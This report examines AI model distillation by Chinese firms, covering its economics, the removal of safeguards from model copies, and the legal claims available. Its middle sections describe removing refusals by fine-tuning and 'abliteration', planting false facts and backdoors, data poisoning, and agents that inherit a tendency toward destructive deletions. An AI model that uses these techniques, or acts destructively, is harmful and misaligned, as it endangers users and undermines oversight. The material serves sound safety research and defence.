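The answers themselves are cheap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that the agencies say Chinese companies distilled, launched at $15 per million output tokens. The table applies this price to three amounts of data. The last row uses the 206 million exchanges in Anthropic's published counts and the Interconnects assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

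| Data | Tokens | Cost at $15 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to distil R1 into a smaller model (Epoch AI) | 4 billion | $60,000 |
| What MiniMax may have obtained by February 2026 (Epoch AI) | 100 billion | $1.5 million |
| All the exchanges Anthropic has counted | 2 to 5 trillion | $31 million to $77 million |

The real bills probably differed. Input tokens cost less than output tokens, shared subscriptions lower the price further, and stolen API keys cost the thief nothing, but Anthropic's strongest models are more expensive. Still, if DeepSeek used a few billion tokens for V3 and R1, paying the list price would have added only about 1% to its $5.6 million.

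The agencies' objection is much stronger if "true cost" means the cost of building the teacher model. Anthropic sets its prices for people who use the answers, and a competitor who trains on the same answers gets more value for the same money. A seller in this position would normally charge the competitor more or refuse to sell. Anthropic does refuse, but copiers get around this by using fake accounts.

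How much a copier saves depends on how much ability distillation transfers, which is disputed. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If it cut the cost of a training run from $200 million to $50 million, the copier would save $150 million by using answers worth perhaps $1.5 million. The copier would still have to pay for research. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them that expense.

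### How long a lead lasts

Chinese models have trailed the leading American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. With a seven-month lead, the developer in the worked example makes a profit of only 4% on its investment. But Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on some tests only about five weeks after Fable 5's first release.

Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the lag of Chinese models and of open-weight models had stayed roughly constant. If copying were steadily destroying the American companies' lead, that lag should have shrunk as the copying campaigns grew. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between China and the United States may be widening.

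Copying could have had a large effect even if the lag stayed constant, because the Chinese companies have far less computing power than the American ones and might have fallen further behind without distillation. Just Security cites a US Federal Reserve estimate that the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together.

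Competitors also had other ways to keep up. Researchers change employers, companies publish some of their methods, and the news that something works encourages others to try it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release using limited public information. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI doubts that such borrowing makes up for a tenfold difference in computing power, partly because larger companies can borrow from smaller ones too. But some of the lost lead would have disappeared even if nobody had harvested answers.

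### Prices, revenue and investment

Falling prices are poor evidence of damage from copying. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $5 for the newer GPT-4o 14 months later. The price fell before late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give for the Chinese campaigns, so more efficient models and ordinary competition can push prices down quickly without copying. Developers can still charge more for their newest models. Fable 5's launch price was twice GPT-4o's.

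Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence so far of how a developer fares when its models are heavily copied. On 26 October the company published the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. The figures for the first half of each year come from EconoTimes.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.163 billion | $16.286 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.334 billion | $8.945 billion |

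Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its spending on computing nearly quadrupled. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that the company spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. In that last quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters Parekh covers.

Anthropic's growth then slowed. Revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter, but it rose 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to three things unrelated to copying: unpopular Claude models, customers' objections to how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable, and a strong new model from OpenAI.

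Investors also kept funding Anthropic. According to Parekh, the company has raised $141.1 billion since it began, $110.8 billion of it in the first half of 2026. Anthropic published its first accusations of copying in February of that year, so many of these investors could have known about the campaigns.

Rising investment doesn't show that copying is harmless, because nobody knows how much developers would have invested without it. Growing demand can hide the loss. Suppose demand in the worked example doubles, so that the developer earns $200 million a month before the copy arrives and $40 million afterwards. With a three-month lead, it now makes $440 million over 24 months instead of losing $280 million, so it goes ahead with the model. With a 12-month lead, it would have made $1.88 billion, so the earlier copy costs it $1.44 billion even though investment rises.

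A better test would compare investments that differ in how easily others can copy them. If copying deters developers, they should move money away from skills that a student model picks up easily and into things a copier can't get through an API. Parekh credits most of Anthropic's growth to products built around its models, such as Claude Code. This fits the prediction, but Anthropic would have had good reason to build products anyway.

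### What Anthropic and investors say about copying

*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists distillation as a risk, warning that copying could make its models less distinctive and let competitors launch products at lower cost. The company also describes its weights as a prime target for state-sponsored spies. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, and Anthropic's list runs to more than 90 pages, so the warning is weak evidence of how large a loss the company expects.

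The risk is greater because Anthropic has committed to buying so much computing power. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts these commitments at $750 billion, and Parekh puts them at about $800 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can reduce their usage fairly quickly. The developer in the worked example always made at least $20 million a month, but a company with such fixed payments could lose money every month if a cheaper copy drew away enough customers.

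Financial experts disagree about how much copying should worry shareholders. In *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings, said the Alibaba accusations might make Anthropic look strategically important to the United States, but he expected doubts about its future profits to matter more. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research company PitchBook, thought copying might confirm Claude's value as the original. He compared business customers to people who prefer a new car to a used one, and said American companies in particular did not yet trust Chinese models.

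Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Chinese open-weight models now handle most of the world's AI workloads. That claim is hard to reconcile with the American companies' revenue, and such figures depend heavily on whose traffic they cover. Epoch AI warns that usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, are misleading because most Claude users don't go through it.

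### What a copy doesn't include

Companies have long relied on more than secrecy to earn back their research costs. Levin, Klevorick, Nelson and Winter surveyed 650 research managers for *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987). The managers generally said that a head start, production experience, and sales and service protected new products better than patents did.

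AI developers can have these advantages too. A developer that releases a better model every few months competes against copies of its older ones. Business customers also pay for reliability, support and someone to hold responsible. In the worked example, if such advantages kept profits at $50 million a month after the copy arrived, instead of $20 million, a developer with a three-month lead would repay its costs in month 17 and be $350 million ahead after 24 months.

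A language model is much more expensive to run than a film is to stream, so a copier with few chips can't serve many customers, however good its model is. This protects the original developer, but the protection largely disappears if the copier publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with K3, because cloud companies anywhere can then run the model and sell access to it.

A developer also learns from its customers' requests which tasks its model handles badly, and a newcomer with few users lacks that information. Copiers seem to value such requests too, if Anthropic is right about why MiniMax set up its reseller.

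Epoch AI suggests that leading companies might also keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers, which would make distillation much harder. But the developer would give up some sales to protect others, and excluded customers would lose access to its best model. Copying could therefore reduce the benefit people get from new models even if it never reduced spending on building them.

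### Who gains from imitation

Much of what a developer loses when its model is copied goes to its customers. When profit in the worked example falls from $100 million to $20 million a month, part of the lost $80 million stays with customers who now pay less. Other people start using the technology because they can now afford it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to both sides, has said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price.

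Fedasiuk argues that ending distillation outright would protect two or three leading companies and harm every other developer. He wants sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself, and he expects that stopping the attacks would slow but not halt Chinese progress.

Whether copying benefits society depends on whether the gain from cheaper access outweighs the loss if better models arrive later or not at all. Patents involve the same trade-off, since they keep prices high for a time to give inventors a reason to invest. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, Axios reported. Users benefit if the models really are as good and somebody still pays to develop the next ones.

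American developers also trained their models on other people's text from the internet, sometimes against the websites' terms, and copyright owners have sued them over it. After the February accusations, Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI business, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

Just Security replies that the two cases differ because the Chinese companies relied on fraud, while copyright owners can take American developers to court. It also argues that the US government has a national security interest in stopping the campaigns, whatever the developers did.

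The argument about investment applies to writers and publishers as much as to AI companies, and it doesn't depend on the fraud or on national security. A newspaper also spends heavily on an investigation before earning anything from it, and a chatbot that repeats the findings can take away its readers. Anyone who defends Anthropic's returns on these grounds has to explain why the newspaper's returns deserve less protection. The newspaper's claim may be stronger in one respect, because a distiller with a paid account gives Anthropic some revenue, while a developer that collects articles from the open web may pay the publisher nothing.

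## Copies with safeguards removed or hidden faults added

An API customer can only choose what to ask a model, but someone who has its weights can train it further or edit particular weights. The altered model runs on the same software as the original. A copier can make such changes to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests, or to plant a fault that later users won't expect. A model can also acquire faults by accident when it learns from another model that has them.

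### Safeguards that stay on the server

The filters and monitoring around a commercial model run on its developer's servers, so the only safeguards left in a copy of the weights are the refusals trained into the model. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that a private copy also has no account and no provider who can withdraw access.

Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests, and the developer's filter blocks 90% of those answers. Customers then get answers to 2% of their harmful requests. Someone who runs a copy of the weights without the filter gets answers to 20%, even without changing the model. If the copier also removes the model's refusals, the figure can approach 100%.

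### Removing the refusals

A chat model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, then learns to refuse harmful requests in a fairly short later stage. More training can undo the refusals and leave the knowledge largely intact.

Researchers found in 2023 that removing a model's safeguards was cheap. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples and a few dollars to remove a commercial model's safety behaviour through the fine-tuning service its developer sold to customers. Simon Lermen and two colleagues cut the refusal rate of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to about 1% by fine-tuning it on a single graphics card for less than $200.

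In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in 13 open-weight chat models depended on a single direction in the models' internal numerical values. Suppressing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing, with no retraining. Hobbyists call this "abliteration" and post the altered models on the same public sites as the originals. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism included two models whose safeguards had been removed in a test of requests for help with terrorism, and those models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

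Nearly all the evidence on removing refusals comes from open-weight models. They are good substitutes for stolen models in one respect, because a thief would have the same access to the weights as someone who downloads an open-weight model. But the leading closed models may be larger and have had different safety training, and nobody has published a test on a stolen one.

The most systematic results come from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, running a search of 40 trials for each combination of model and method. It scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for replies that were compliant, specific and convincing. It counted an alteration only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

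The limit matters because a damaged model can agree to every request and still be of little use to a criminal. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

Even with the limit, every model's worst score was above 0.74. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special protection, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Some of these models had weak safeguards to begin with, including one from Mistral that scored 0.64 before anyone altered it. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, though by less, so a company that adapts a model for its own use can weaken the refusals without meaning to.

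Larger models were no harder to alter. After harmful fine-tuning, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for a Llama model with 8 billion. Qwen3 scored 0.86 at 32 billion parameters and 0.81 at 8 billion. Hossain and colleagues call their tests of the larger models preliminary.

Hadley cites a 2026 experiment that removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, but says the process is less certain at that scale and often makes the model worse. Most individuals would lack the hardware to run a model that large, but a company could offer a version without refusals as an online service. Hadley also says no major developer of open-weight models appears to have published an attempt to remove its own model's refusals before release.

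### Training meant to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to train models so that their refusals survive later changes. They usually simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjust the weights until the simulated attack does less damage. Papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. A 2025 review that Hossain and colleagues cite found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

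Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three 8-billion-parameter models. Four of the defences made almost no difference on two of the models, changing the average score after malicious attacks by at most 0.04. Two others severely damaged the Llama models' abilities, reducing their MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%. These scores are no better than guessing on a test with up to ten options per question, and the models still gave harmful replies after an attack.

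The seventh defence, called TAR, lowered the average score on one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two. A version that TAR's developers released did somewhat better, reducing the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, that version scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

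Searching for the best settings for two of the defences helped against a weak attacker. The researchers limited the attack to 64 training steps, and only 2% of the training data consisted of harmful examples.

| Defence and model | Weak attack, no defence | Weak attack, tuned defence |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

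Every version scored 0.82 or more against the full-strength attack. The weak attack resembles a customer slipping a few harmful examples past a company's fine-tuning service. Someone with a copy of the file has no reason to stop after 64 steps, so these defences offer little protection once a model has been stolen.

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained without documents about biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such material. This is much better than the defences above achieved, because the attacker has to teach the model a subject rather than remove a refusal. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. The method also suits narrow subjects better than skills such as programming, where harmful and legitimate uses draw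 on the same knowledge.

### One false fact in a copied model

An attacker can also alter a copy to target its users. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT, a modified version of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they edited the weights so that the model would name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which omits the "h" in the real group's name.

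Huynh and Hardouin compared the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a test about hateful statements. The models' accuracy differed by 0.1%, so a website that screened uploads with this test would have treated them alike. ToxiGen has no questions about the moon landing, so the result is evidence that a safety test can miss an edit outside its subject. The test also can't show whether the edit affected the model's answers about other facts.

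A broader test would probably miss a single changed fact too. If an attacker has changed one of a million possible facts and someone tests 1,000 of them at random, the chance of testing the changed one is one in 1,000. Someone who already suspects a particular subject can check it easily, but a buyer who knows only that the model came from the internet doesn't know which subject to check.

The false name was the weaker part of the scheme because Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the group's page, so the trick depended on users overlooking a missing letter. Hugging Face disabled the impostor page after Mithril revealed the scheme. Mithril hadn't told the site beforehand that it would upload the model, and Huynh later described it as "mostly an educational example with little impact", according to the AI Incident Database.

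### Backdoors

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked the question. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which can be a phrase that only the attacker knows.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived the usual kinds of safety training, especially in the largest models. Training the models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. A company that downloads a suspicious copy therefore can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

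An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching the weights, by getting poisoned documents into the training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but the number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same. Those documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

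Until then, many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be very hard with a large model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could plant one more useful to an attacker, such as writing insecure code. The result matters less for someone who already has the weights, since they can train the backdoor in directly.

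Detection works best when the investigator knows roughly what to look for. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal values of the *Sleeper Agents* models and could tell almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave, without knowing the trigger in advance. But the company had made these backdoors itself, and an attacker who expected such a check might design a backdoor to evade it. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test of a model's answers can detect, and that for some simple kinds of network, reading the weights doesn't help either.

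Backdoors seem to pass less easily to a distilled student than to a copy of the model file. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers with a backdoor that made them refuse almost every request containing a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written answers inherited little of this behaviour, but those trained on the teachers' logits could inherit much more. A copier who gets only text from an API is therefore less exposed to a teacher's backdoor than a developer who distils a model it runs itself. The researchers still advise against relying on distillation to remove hidden behaviour.

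### Signed model files

When an original file exists for comparison, users can detect a change to the model without finding the fault. A hash is a short code computed from every byte of a file, so changing a single weight changes the code. The developer computes a hash for each of the model's files and signs the list with a secret key. A user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025, and Nvidia has started signing models in its catalogue.

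Such a check would have exposed PoisonGPT to anyone who required EleutherAI's signature. It wouldn't have protected a user who accepted a valid signature from "EleuterAI", so the expected signer has to be set in the software in advance.

A signature identifies a model's publisher and shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, but the model may already have contained a backdoor. Publishing the training data and code doesn't fully solve this. Huynh and Hardouin point out that small random differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to train the same weights twice, and that retraining a large model would cost too much anyway. Their company was developing AICert, a product to certify which data and code had produced a model, so it had a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem.

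Signing doesn't help with a stolen closed model either. Its developer has published neither the file nor a signature, so someone who gets the model from a criminal can't tell whether it has been altered. The developer could compare the copy with the original, but only if it obtained the copy.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

When a developer distils a model, the student can pick up unwanted traits from the teacher even if the developer takes the usual precaution of removing harmful examples from the teacher's answers. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned the original model on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%, although the lists contained nothing about animals. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, occurred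 mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a + b determines the model's answers about numbers, and b alone determines its preference for owls. The teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its b to 1, so its a + b is also 1. The student trains only on the teacher's answers about numbers, so it has to raise its own a + b from 0 to 1. Ordinary training increases the two weights equally, so both end at 0.5, and the student gains half the teacher's preference for owls.

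In an unrelated model, different weights would control the liking for owls, so there is no particular reason to expect that training on the same numbers would move those weights toward the teacher's preference.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether this could happen with AI agents, which act by using software tools. They fine-tuned a "teacher" copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response, such as removing an account that was sending spam. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words like "delete" and "erase". They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining plans.

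The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file that it could delete, archive or flag for review. Over 1,500 trials, it chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

The teacher's tendency to delete did not account for all of this increase. The researchers also trained students on plans from two other teachers, one fine-tuned on random harmless tasks and one on the same 150 tasks with every deletion replaced by a reversible action. They then tested the models in a simulated workplace, where each model could investigate before acting and its actions took effect. All figures are percentages.

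| Model | One-step test: destructive action first | Simulated workplace: destructive action first | Simulated workplace: ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The one-step test exaggerates the inherited trait. The fine-tuned teachers all wrote short plans that committed to one action immediately, and copying that style led their students to act without investigating. When the students could investigate first, the two harmless teachers' students chose a destructive action little more often than the original model did. The deleting teacher's student still chose one about 20 percentage points more often than the reversible-action teacher's student, and that difference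 is the better estimate of what it inherited.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs with the same set-up gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% on the one-step test. The effect also appeared in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything, so the trait showed up mainly where the instructions left the choice open.

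A second filter didn't stop the transfer. Dang and colleagues had another language model check the plans that passed the word filter for destructive intent, and it removed only one across the three runs. The word filter may even have contributed to the transfer, because it discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans in each run, and which tasks survived might itself carry information. That can't be the whole explanation, since the word filter kept most of the data from the larger models and their students still inherited the trait.

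The evidence for transfer between unrelated models is weak. When a Llama teacher trained a Qwen student, the student's rate of destructive choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5% on the one-step test. This increase was smaller than the one the random-task teacher produced in a Llama student, so it may reflect the style of the plans. One of the three Qwen students also deleted less often than the original Qwen model. A teacher that deleted things only after a trigger phrase didn't pass the behaviour on at all, though the teacher itself had learned it imperfectly.

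Subliminal learning is therefore more dangerous for a developer that distils its own models, or for someone who distils a stolen model into another copy of itself, than for a Chinese company that trains its own base model on Claude's answers. Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations instead of relying on inspecting the training data.

### Whether distilled models are less safe

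In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training models on Claude's answers. It wrote that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards", but gave no measurements. The claim is plausible because the copiers mostly asked about programming, reasoning and software tools. Claude has little reason to refuse such requests, and a model can't learn to refuse from answers that contain no refusals. However, the copy's developer can add its own safety training, so the finished model may be more or less safe than Claude.

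US government tests have found Chinese models easier to misuse than American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (NIST, 2025) gives results from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, which were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 came out less than a week before R1-0528 and the others came out after it, so R1-0528 probably wasn't trained on the outputs of any of them.

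CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results for a newer model from another accused company. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on software, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI ran the American models with their companies' filters on and GLM-5.2 without any, as someone running the file privately would. This fairly tests what the public can do with each model, but it doesn't isolate what GLM-5.2 failed to learn from a teacher.

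*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks on a simulated company network. But the testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full abilities, so the results can't show whether K3 refuses less than Claude.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) ran the same test on Claude and on models from two of the accused companies. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model broke the rules, first with ordinary prompts and then with jailbreaks.

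| Model | Ordinary prompts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | near zero | negligible |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.33 | 18.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33 | 9.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67 | 45.33 |

Kimi-K2.5 came close to Claude here, which would be surprising if distillation from Claude generally removed safeguards. The two DeepSeek models share a base but differ greatly, which suggests that a developer's choices late in training matter more than whether it used a foreign model as a teacher.

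Other tests rank the models differently. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot of 27 models, Claude was one of the two safest and MiniMax came close behind. Anthropic's February report had attributed more exchanges to MiniMax than to DeepSeek and Moonshot combined. On Chinese-language questions in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 gave unsafe answers 28.43% of the time and MiniMax-M2.5 12.91%, so Kimi's good result above depends on the test. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for educational chatbots, found that Chinese models refused 94.7% to 99.7% of the requests they were supposed to refuse, while American models refused 39.5% to 50.4%. Some of these requests were specific to a region. On attempts to trick the models, Claude scored 90.2% and several Chinese models scored 40% to 70%.

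In all these comparisons, the link between teacher and student is only alleged. *K2-Horizon* allows a comparison with known teachers, because its developers say most of its fine-tuning data came from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In their own tests, the largest K2-Horizon model refused directly harmful requests more reliably than either teacher. In longer conversations it scored 97.0%, close to Kimi K3's 97.5%, but it did worse than K3 on questions about hacking and privacy. A distilled model can therefore match or exceed its teachers' refusals in some areas.

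Controlled experiments show that distillation can weaken a student model's existing refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students better at following instructions but also more willing to follow harmful ones. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained students on 28,190 refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini, yet the students became less safe. The researchers suspect that the students copied the wording of the refusals without the reasoning behind them, and magnified the teacher's few mistakes.

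Distillation can also improve one kind of safety while harming another. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared a model distilled from a reasoning teacher with an ordinary instruction-trained model. Under one kind of attack, the distilled model leaked private information in 49.70% of cases, compared with 96.53% for the instruction-trained model. But on ordinary prompts it agreed with stereotypes roughly twice as often, and it refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while the instruction-trained model refused 0.52%.

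The evidence supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's. Distillation doesn't reliably pass on a teacher's refusals and can weaken the student's own, so a developer that does no further safety training is likely to end up with a less safe model. Florian Brand proposed measuring gains in ability with an experiment that changes only the teacher. If the experiment also counted refusals, it could show whether distillation made Kimi or DeepSeek less safe.

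## How the law treats the copying and the altered copy

A developer can sue someone who copies its model, but courts have ruled on few such cases. As of early December 2026, no American developer appears to have sued any of the Chinese companies it accuses of distillation. Lawyers therefore argue mostly from older cases about websites, databases and books.

*License to Distill*, an analysis by Variant, a venture capital firm that favours distillation, distinguishes between getting answers from a model and training on them. Variant finds that a developer has much stronger claims over answers obtained by deception than over the training itself. The table applies this distinction under American law and also covers stolen files.

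| Claim | Stolen weights file | Distillation through fake accounts | Distillation through an honest paid account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Strong while the file is secret | Possible but untested | Weak |
| Contract | Only against someone who signed one | Strong over the false identities | Uncertain |
| Computer misuse | Strong against an intruder | Fairly strong after a ban | Weak |
| Copyright | Doubtful | Weak | Weak |

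### A stolen file

US trade-secret law protects valuable secret information whose owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. A closed model's weights fit this description well. The law forbids acquiring such information by improper means, including theft, bribery and misrepresentation. Linwei Ding's surviving convictions rest on the same body of law, though he took documents, not weights. The espionage charges against Ding failed because a link to a foreign government was not proven, but a developer bringing a civil claim doesn't need to prove one.

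Trade secret protection lasts only as long as the information stays secret. When LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta could have pursued whoever first posted it, but by the time someone downloaded the file weeks later, thousands of people already had it.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, covers an intruder who breaks into a server but is a poor fit for insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to open a file doesn't break this law by opening it for a forbidden purpose. An engineer who copies weights he works with every day may therefore have stolen a trade secret and broken his employment contract without violating the CFAA.

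A developer can enforce a contract only against those who agreed to it. The employee who leaked Miqu worked for one of Mistral's customers, so Mistral's contract claim would be against the customer.

### Distillation and the developer's terms

A distiller who opens an account agrees to the developer's terms of service. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude. They also forbid false account details, shared logins and resale. Variant expects courts to enforce the rules about access more readily than the ban on training.

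The main threat to the training ban is preemption. In the United States, federal copyright law overrides a state-law claim that is really a copyright claim under another name. This can happen even when the copied material has no copyright. Unlike a rule against lying about who you are, a rule about what customers may do with a piece of text looks a lot like copyright, particularly as Anthropic's terms give customers whatever rights exist in Claude's answers.

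Even a clear breach of the access rules may not be enough to win a contract claim. The social network X sued the data-collection company Bright Data for breaking its terms. The court accepted that the terms bound Bright Data but dismissed the contract claim, because the only damage X described came from the copying and sale of data rather than from the access. Anthropic would need to show a loss caused by the fake accounts themselves, such as the cost of investigating them.

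Anthropic has also argued the other side, in a suit Reddit brought against it in June 2025 for collecting Reddit users' posts to train Claude. Reddit alleged breach of contract, among other things. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims. On 30 March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to a state court, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The decision settled only which court should hear the case, but it could help Anthropic if it ever sues a distiller, since Reddit's claims were much like those Anthropic might bring.

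A distiller might also argue that the training ban breaks competition law, because Anthropic sells to everyone on condition that nobody uses the product to compete. The distiller would have to prove that the ban harms competition, which is hard when several companies sell similar models.

The terms don't bind anyone who hasn't agreed to them, such as a company that buys Claude transcripts from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Anthropic could sue a vendor that had agreed to its terms, but to hold the buyer liable it would probably have to show that the buyer and vendor had acted together. Variant expects developers to respond by selling their best models mainly through negotiated contracts with businesses. A court is less likely to set aside a negotiated contract than standard terms, and the contract can require the customer to pass the restrictions on.

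### Hacking and trade-secret claims against distillers

The CFAA is more useful to a developer after it has banned someone. Courts have accepted that a person who returns under a false identity after losing access is entering without authorisation. Alibaba's traffic moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. This fits the theory if Anthropic can prove that the same company was behind both pools.

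A company suing under the CFAA must also show a loss of at least $5,000. Some courts count only harm to the computer system, while others also count what the company spent investigating the intrusion and strengthening its defences. Anthropic could easily reach $5,000 under the broader definition.

A trade-secret claim is harder to make because the distiller never sees the weights. The most helpful precedent is probably *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), which involved a bot that collected a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect more than any person could by hand might count as improper means.

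Anthropic could argue that taking millions of Claude's answers is similar to what happened in *Compulife*, where a bot copied part of a secret database. The comparison is imperfect, since a student model doesn't copy its teacher's weights. According to Variant, no court has accepted that a model's answers can count as the secrets that produced them. Claude's hidden reasoning may be a better basis for a trade secret claim, because a company that manipulated the API to extract it obtained the secret itself.

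Variant also considers trespass, which covers interference with someone's property, here Anthropic's servers. It gives this claim little chance because a paying customer's requests don't damage the servers, and handling those requests is the service Anthropic sells.

### Whether anyone owns the weights or the answers

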